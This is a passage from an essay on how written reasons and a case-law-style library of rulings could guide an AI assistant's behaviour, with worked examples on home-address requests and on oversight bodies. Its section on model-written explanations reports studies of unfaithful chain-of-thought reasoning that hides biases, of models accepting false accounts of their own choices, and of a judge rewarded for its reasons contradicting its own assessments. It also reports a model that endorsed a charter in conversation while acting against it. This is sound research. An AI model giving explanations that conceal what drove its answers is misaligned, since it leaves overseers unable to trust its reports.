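These results are reassuring about people's preferences, but less so about their reasons. Ten of Grassi's participants never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures they were shown. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An annotator might also write something just to fill a compulsory "explain your choice" box.

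*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or plot quality, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights by fitting models to the choices. On average, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. The earlier studies that *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reviews typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

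Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, had average correlations 0.17 lower than the choosers themselves for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the choosers weren't just inferring the weights from their own choices.

However, the participants saw a list of the attributes and knew beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. AI answers come with no such list. A developer could get closer to these conditions by giving reviewers a list of factors before they judge, and Wu similarly suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. A developer could also repeat the test by using a reviewer's labels to estimate what she responds to and comparing this with her stated reasons.

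A reason may be useful even if it didn't cause the judgment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the right-hand pair appealed to her. The cause matters even less on Schauer's view that reasons are commitments. If the reviewer would stand by "because the user must serve legal papers" in later cases, the assistant can follow that reason whatever caused her original judgment. But if her later labels keep depending on something else, the model will learn different things from the labels and the reasons.

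Preference labels avoid the problem for some hidden influences but not others. Annotation software can show the two answers in random order, so the effect of position averages out over many labels. Invented reasons don't average out in the same way, since a hundred shoppers might all praise the knit. But random order won't help if reviewers unknowingly favour long answers. Their labels will teach the reward model to favour length, and there will be no written reasons to check the labels against.

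Bad labels can also be hard to detect. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When Wu reversed half of them, picking the answer the model scored highest out of up to 64 was no better than picking one at random. The scores of the picked answers still rose as the number of answers increased.

### Explanations written by models

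Many developers have models write the critiques instead, but a model's explanation can also leave out what determined its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes had systematic biases and wrote arguments justifying the biased answer without ever mentioning the bias. Models trained to reason before answering did this less often, but still did it.

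In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and look at cases where the model switches to B. They count the model's reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the professor. Results can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

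*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence. For instance, if the professor's opinion led a model to look for arguments for B, and its answer really depended on those arguments, an explanation that gave only the arguments would be incomplete but not false.

An incomplete explanation can be bad training data. If a judge favours long answers but its critiques mention only accuracy, a model trained on them will wrongly learn that longer answers are more accurate.

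Models can also justify choices they didn't make. Wu had fifteen models compare answers, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the answer it had in fact rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Written reasons helped some models stick to their choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 52% of the time when it had given only a verdict, but 1.5% of the time when it had also explained the verdict. Simple pressure was far more effective than the false account. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

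The same doubt applies to the model that learns from the reasons. In the experiment on trading voyages, a model endorsed the charter in conversation but still chose the cheapest crew, and models given bare rules sometimes used them to excuse harmful acts.

A developer can test whether a stated reason makes a difference, for example by taking the legal papers out of the creditor's request and checking whether the assistant still helps. *Lie to Me* also describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. These tests can reveal that a stated reason had no effect, but a model can pass them and still fail to mention something else that influenced its decision. Rewarding better explanations is not enough either, since a reward for reasons alone led one judge to contradict its own assessments.

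Using only preference labels would remove the misleading explanations but not the hidden influences behind them. It would also leave the developer without a stated reason to test.

### Vague reasons and wrong ones

Some of Wu's participants wrote only general praise that could have applied to either answer. If a reviewer writes that an answer is "more helpful and informative", her reason adds almost nothing to the label.

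Longer feedback isn't necessarily better. Tayal and colleagues point out that a more detailed instruction helps an agent only if it can connect the words to something it can perceive or do. Accurate feedback can also mislead. For example, a program may correctly report an error, but the model may attribute it to the wrong part of its code.

A precise reason that names the wrong feature does more harm than a vague one. Suppose the reviewer rules that the assistant should help Mr Hale's creditor "because the user mentioned a court". The assistant may then refuse a landlord who mentions only an eviction notice, and help a stalker who has learned to mention a court. This mistake is easy to miss because courts and legal papers usually go together. In Horty's logic, a mistaken reason likewise binds more cases than a bare ruling would.

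In the example of the red and blue boxes, reasons improve the reward model's choices on average if they are right more than half the time. A reward model that gives equal credit to size and redness has a 50% chance of preferring a large blue box to a small red one. If a reason makes it rely entirely on the named feature, that chance rises to 95% when the reason correctly names size and falls to 5% when it wrongly names redness.

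Forecasting the reward model's choices takes more reliable reasons. A reviewer who trusts her reason will predict the large blue box with 95% confidence. Her expected Brier score is about 0.05 if the reason is right and 0.86 if it is wrong. Without a reason she would say 50% and score 0.25. If $q$ is the probability that her reason is right, trusting it improves her forecasts only when

$$0.0475\,q + 0.8575\,(1-q) < 0.25,$$

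which requires $q$ to be above 0.75. The threshold remains three-quarters if the 95% and 5% become, say, 80% and 20%. Reasons that are right 60% of the time would therefore make the reward model better on average but the reviewer's forecasts worse, unless she knew how unreliable her reasons were and allowed for it.

A preference label contains no written reason that could name the wrong feature, but the learner may still infer that feature on its own. Whether the mistake comes from a written reason or from the learner, a ruling on a request that involves legal papers but doesn't mention a court limits the damage, even if nobody has noticed the mistake.

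### The same verdict for different reasons

Reviewers can agree on an answer but disagree about why it is right. *LiTEx* (2025) calls this within-label variation. It covers a task where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, and it sorts their explanations into eight types.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied these types to two other datasets for the same task, LiveNLI and VariErr. One passage describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the statement paired with it calls the hunches unrealistic. Two annotators pointed out that the passage doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one concluded that the question was open and the other that the passage contradicted the statement. A third also saw a contradiction, but argued that the author had given evidence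 for the hunches.

The annotators also tended to give different types of reasons. In LiveNLI, one relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. Even when all four annotators gave the same verdict, two of them used the same type of reason only 62% of the time in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr.

Hong and colleagues conclude from a chance-corrected measure of agreement that people differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Annotators who used the same type of reason tended to agree on the verdict, but those who agreed on the verdict were less likely to have used the same type of reason.

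Simple agreement rates don't support that conclusion. Averaging the figures that Hong and colleagues report gives the following results for pairs of annotators:

| Dataset | Same verdict | Same type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| LiveNLI | 50% | 58% |
| VariErr | 67% | 66% |

The comparison also depends on how many types of reason the researchers distinguish. Annotators would agree on reasons more often with two broad types, and rarely with fifty. The data therefore show that annotators who agree on a verdict often have different reasons, but not that reasons vary more than verdicts in general. The task also differs from judging an assistant's answers. Still, such differences in reasons may partly explain why the reward model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on one group's reasons found few of the points that another group made.

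Preference labels hide such disagreements completely. Suppose two reviewers both rule that the assistant should help Mr Hale's creditor, one because of the legal papers and the other because the address is in a public register. Their labels would match, but they would still disagree about the landlord whose former tenant isn't in the register, and a reward model trained on the labels couldn't reliably predict either reviewer's decision in that case. If the developer merged the two explanations, they might produce a reason that neither reviewer held. Keeping them separate would at least show that the reviewers need to decide a case like the landlord's next.

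## How would a growing body of rulings be kept consistent, and who would rule?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared their written norms to a constitution that courts fill in case by case, but neither has described a practice in which earlier rulings bind later ones. Amanda Askell, the main author of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, said on the AI and law podcast *Scaling Laws* that she could imagine "a body of case law" (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Each entry would describe a situation, how Claude should have reasoned about it and how it actually did.

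*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, is just as tentative. Anthropic writes that it "may publish" some of its more specific guidelines alongside examples of hard cases, and that it will use others mainly in training without publishing them widely. If a guideline conflicts with the constitution, Anthropic intends to amend the constitution, which judges cannot do.

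A model already decides many cases under the constitution. According to Askell, one part of training gives a model the whole constitution and several answers, and asks which answer fits it best. The choice becomes a reward, but nobody treats it as a precedent that later choices have to follow.

OpenAI's paired examples come closer to published rulings because each shows which side OpenAI takes in a concrete conflict. OpenAI usually writes them about hard requests near a decision boundary and leaves out details that would obscure the conflict. It keeps them few and relies on broader sets of tests to cover more of the rare situations that arise only when very many people use a model. But the staff who write the examples choose them to illustrate principles, and OpenAI describes no duty to follow an example later or explain why a later case differs.

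### How many rulings does a subject need?

A library of rulings is practical only if a manageable number of them settles most requests. The 26 factors that CATO used for trade secrets can combine in $2^{26}$ ways, or about 67 million, which is too many to rule on individually. A later decision-maker can therefore nearly always find some difference between a new case and an old one.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, argues that fewer than 150 precedents could be enough if each settles an issue instead of a whole case. He arranges the factors in a tree of narrower questions, such as whether the information was valuable. Each question depends directly on at most five factors or sub-questions, so at most $2^5 = 32$ rulings settle it, and many need far fewer. For example, whether the owner took enough care with outsiders depends only on whether he disclosed the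 secret to them and whether he restricted those disclosures. Only three of the four combinations are possible, because he can't restrict a disclosure he never made.

Splitting cases into issues also lets part of a precedent apply without the rest. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the court held that the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade could be a trade secret even if other people could easily duplicate it. The defendants had broken a confidence, so a defendant who had instead bribed an employee could distinguish *Mason* as a whole, but its ruling about duplication would still count against him.

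The same method would shrink the home-address problem, in which eight factors give 256 situations. Suppose the developer groups the factors under three questions:

- Does the user have an official need for the address? (legal papers, registered process server)
- Has the person kept the address private? (public register, agreement to be contacted, removal from directories)
- Would the person be in danger? (dispute, hiding, threats)

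These need at most 4, 8 and 8 rulings, and combining the three answers needs at most 8 more, so 28 rulings could settle all 256 situations. But the developer has to assume that the factors under one question don't affect the answers to the others. A person's agreement to be contacted might be evidence that she isn't in danger, but this grouping uses it only to judge privacy.

Bench-Capon calls his estimate "rather sanguine". It assumes that each factor is simply present or absent, but under American trade secret law, the extent of security measures, for example, also matters. The law also changes, and any collection of past decisions probably includes some that were biased or wrong. The 150 precedents would also have to be the right ones. CATO had 148 cases, but litigants don't bring one case for each gap in the law. A developer, however, can write a request for every undecided combination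 of factors.

### Checking one new ruling

Software can compare each new ruling with the old ones, using Horty's test that no two rulings may rank the same reasons in opposite orders. Suppose the library for home addresses contains two rulings so far. In the first, a reviewer helped Mr Hale's creditor because the creditor had legal papers to serve, even though the two men were in a dispute and Mr Hale had taken his address off online directories. In the second, she refused to help the man looking for his former partner because the partner was hiding from him.

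Now a registered process server asks for the home address of a judge he has to serve with papers. The judge has received death threats and has had her address removed from directories. A second reviewer wants to refuse.

1. She lists the factors. The papers and the user's registration favour helping. The threats and the removal from directories favour refusing.
2. The program looks for a ruling that already forces the outcome. The first ruling forces help only if nobody has threatened the person, and the second forces refusal only if the person is hiding from the user. Neither applies, so the reviewer may decide either way.
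3. She writes, "Refuse, because the judge has had her address removed from directories." This ranks the removal above the papers, but Mr Hale's case ranked the papers above the removal. The program rejects her reason, though not her refusal.
4. She tries again with "Refuse, because somebody has threatened the judge." This contradicts neither ruling, so the program accepts it and counts how many situations it would settle.

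| Proposed ruling | Consistent with the library? | Situations it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, because of the removal from directories | no | – |
| Refuse, because of the threats | yes | 32 |
| Refuse, because of the threats and the removal together | yes | 16 |
| Help, because a registered process server has papers to serve | yes | 16 |

Three of these rulings pass the test, including one in which the assistant helps, so the test can't show the reviewer which is right. A practical objection to the broadest refusal is that it may leave some litigants with no way to deliver their papers. When the assistant turned away the man looking for his former partner, it could still send him to a process server, who need not reveal the address. Under the broadest refusal, it would also turn away process servers whenever somebody has threatened the person being served.

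The ruling about the former partner already settled 8 of the 32 situations, so 24 are new. A useful program would show the reviewer several of these new situations before storing her decision. In one of them, a process server is looking for somebody who received a threat but never tried to keep the address private.

### When rulings disagree

This check assumes that every reviewer can read every earlier ruling, but members of a large team decide cases at the same time. Di Florio and colleagues can treat two decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous in their logic, so that neither binds the other, because the second court could not have read the first one's reasons. Two careful reviewers could therefore add contradictory rulings to the library in the same week.

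Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by preferring the later decision of the higher court, after excluding decisions that are not binding. Their model follows the civil courts of England and Wales. It excludes rulings by county courts, which set no binding precedent, and rulings that a court with the necessary power has overruled. It also excludes decisions made *per incuriam*, in which the court went against a precedent that bound it.

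These exceptions affect each other. Suppose a senior panel rules that the assistant should help a process server, and an ordinary reviewer later decides the opposite. Her decision is *per incuriam* and binds nobody. But if the panel had already overruled its earlier decision, hers contradicted no binding ruling, so it counts. To find out which rulings are in force, a program may have to trace a long chain of earlier ones.

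Whether a ruling binds depends on place as well as time and rank, so each entry has to record where it applies. For example, a ruling that relied on California's rules for serving papers shouldn't bind another reviewer handling a request from Germany.

The rulings in a consistent library can still depend on which case came first. Suppose one reviewer thinks that legal papers outweigh a dispute, and another thinks the opposite. If the first reviewer decides Mr Hale's case before the landlord with the eviction notice asks for help, the second must follow her reason and help the landlord. If the landlord asks first, the second reviewer refuses because of the dispute. The first can then still help Mr Hale's creditor, but only if her reason includes the public register. The creditor gets help either way, but whether later landlords get help depends on which of the two requests came first. A developer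 could avoid some of this by having reviewers decide a batch of cases together before any ruling becomes binding.

### Do vivid cases make bad rules?

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law for deciding the case first and working out the principle afterwards. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that this order tends to distort the principle. Anyone who states a general reason has to imagine the other cases it will cover, and the case at hand comes to mind most easily. The judge therefore overestimates how typical it is, much as people overestimate the risk of a hurricane a week after one. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. She also treats the case as an anchor, adjusting too little from it, and focuses on whichever features happen to be prominent in it. For example, a reviewer reading the message from Mr Hale's creditor, who is polite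 and has an ordinary debt to recover, may picture most people who mention court papers as being like him.

Defenders of the common law reply that later cases correct such mistakes. Schauer doubts that they do so reliably. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time may be very good, but if courts see only the other 1%, they will be tempted to keep changing it. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 address requests under such a rule and gets 1,000 wrong. An amendment that fixes half of those mistakes but makes 1% of the correct answers wrong removes 500 errors and adds 990. A reviewer who reads only complaints about the old rule will see the errors the amendment fixes but not the ones it adds.

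Other mistakes are never corrected because no one raises them again. People seldom go to court when an earlier decision makes the outcome clear, even if that decision was wrong. Similarly, creditors who learn that an assistant always refuses will stop asking. A correction is also a response to a single case and can introduce a new distortion.

OpenAI's account of how it revises its model spec gives some support to this worry. Public complaints and failures found in testing are among the main causes of revisions, and the published examples are mostly borderline cases. Such cases help clarify a rule but are a poor basis for estimating how often it works. However, OpenAI also tests its models on scenarios meant to cover as much of the spec as possible, which gives it a broader view than a court has.

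Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that judges have these biases but thinks common-law habits counteract them, because a judge who reads precedents and looks for analogies considers other sets of facts besides the present one. Neither Sherwin nor Schauer measured how courts perform. Chen and Zhang's experiment gives Sherwin's reply little support, since in most groups people who had just read 15 similar cases judged a new one no better than people with written guidelines.

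Rules written in advance have a similar weakness. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that rule-makers increasingly act after notorious and often unrepresentative events. Schauer does not conclude that legislatures should replace courts. He and Sherwin advise judges to decide narrowly until they have seen more cases. A refusal of the process server's request is narrower if it relies on the threats and the removal together, because it then settles 16 situations instead of 32.

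Rachlinski (2006), in another reply to Schauer, contrasts courts, which build law from the bottom up, with legislatures, which build it from the top down. A developer can do some of both. Unlike a court, it could test a reviewer's reason on a random sample of past requests, including those nobody complained about, before making the reason binding.

### Who gets to rule?

For now, company staff decide. Askell said that many hard questions about Claude's behaviour come to her, that her team consults specialists, and that she takes some questions to people above her. She also gave a reason for having a few people oversee all the norms, which is that the model might end up with different values in different areas if many teams each added norms for their own. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the model spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

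Under both arrangements, the company that writes the norms also interprets them and trains the model on them. Askell regards the constitution as binding on her, because Anthropic has to change and republish the text to train Claude in a different direction. But the blogger thezvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who has to approve such a change.

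Bringing in outside experts would not satisfy Caputo. In the case repository that Feng and colleagues proposed, experts choose which facts to vary, so groups with no experts among them have no say in what makes two cases alike. Majority voting can exclude minority views, as happened when Anthropic let members of the public help write a constitution and kept only the principles that most voters supported. According to Caputo, language models already tend to reproduce the majority view in their training data. The people who most need protection from a careless ruling on home addresses, such as those hiding from a violent partner, are probably a small minority of those users ask about.

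Under Caputo's remedy, models would need higher-order principles about when minority rights should prevail over majority opinion, and the public would debate which similarities between cases should count. He compares this debate to Congress passing a law to overturn a court's decision.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) suggests a way for the public to take part. Each participant picks a principle, such as fairness, and a language model generates examples of how it might apply. The participant marks the examples that match what she meant. Researchers then look for cases that people with different principles decided in the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" because people can agree on what to do in a case without agreeing on why. The paper reports no experiment and leaves open which decisions would become precedents. The language model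 might also generate mostly typical examples, although disputed ones are more useful.

Sunstein thinks the decision matters more than its justification, and that announcing a general principle risks shutting out people who reject it. This is a problem for anyone who wants rulings to come with reasons. The ruling by the two reviewers who help Mr Hale's creditor for different reasons settles 16 situations if they record only the outcome, but would settle 32 if they could agree on the papers as the reason. A diverse panel may therefore have to choose between a ruling that everyone accepts and one that guides more cases. Caputo would let participants write justifications for their decisions, which would at least keep the competing reasons on record.

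### A board outside the company

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, already has an outside body, the Oversight Board, review selected appeals against its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and other prominent figures as members. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations about general rules.

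Under the Board's charter, Meta also considers whether it can apply a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context. This kind of precedent is narrower than even Horty's result model, which also covers cases stronger than the original. The Board's reasons affect similar but not identical posts only if Meta accepts a recommendation and changes its policy. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated or altered content after the Board recommended it.

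The published figures on compliance concern these recommendations, and they measure different things:

| Who counted | Recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Board, since 2021 | 317 | 74% implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, already its practice |
| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 326 | 80% that it committed to implement or to explore implementing |
| Meta, second half of 2025 | 89 | 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term, 2 with no further updates |

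The first row comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, and the second from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The third adds up the lists in Meta's appendix on the Board for that half-year. The Board's 74% is better supported than Meta's 80%, because Meta has to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). But it still includes unfinished work. An overall completion rate can't be calculated from the appendix either, since it covers only 89 recommendations.

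Meta funds the Board, and an AI company that set up a similar board would have to protect that board's independence in the same way. Checking whether the company followed the rulings would be harder than it is with Meta, because outsiders can often find a similar public post that Meta has left up, but conversations with an assistant are private. If a board ruled that the assistant should help Mr Hale's creditor, the board would need the developer's records to find out whether the next creditor got any help.
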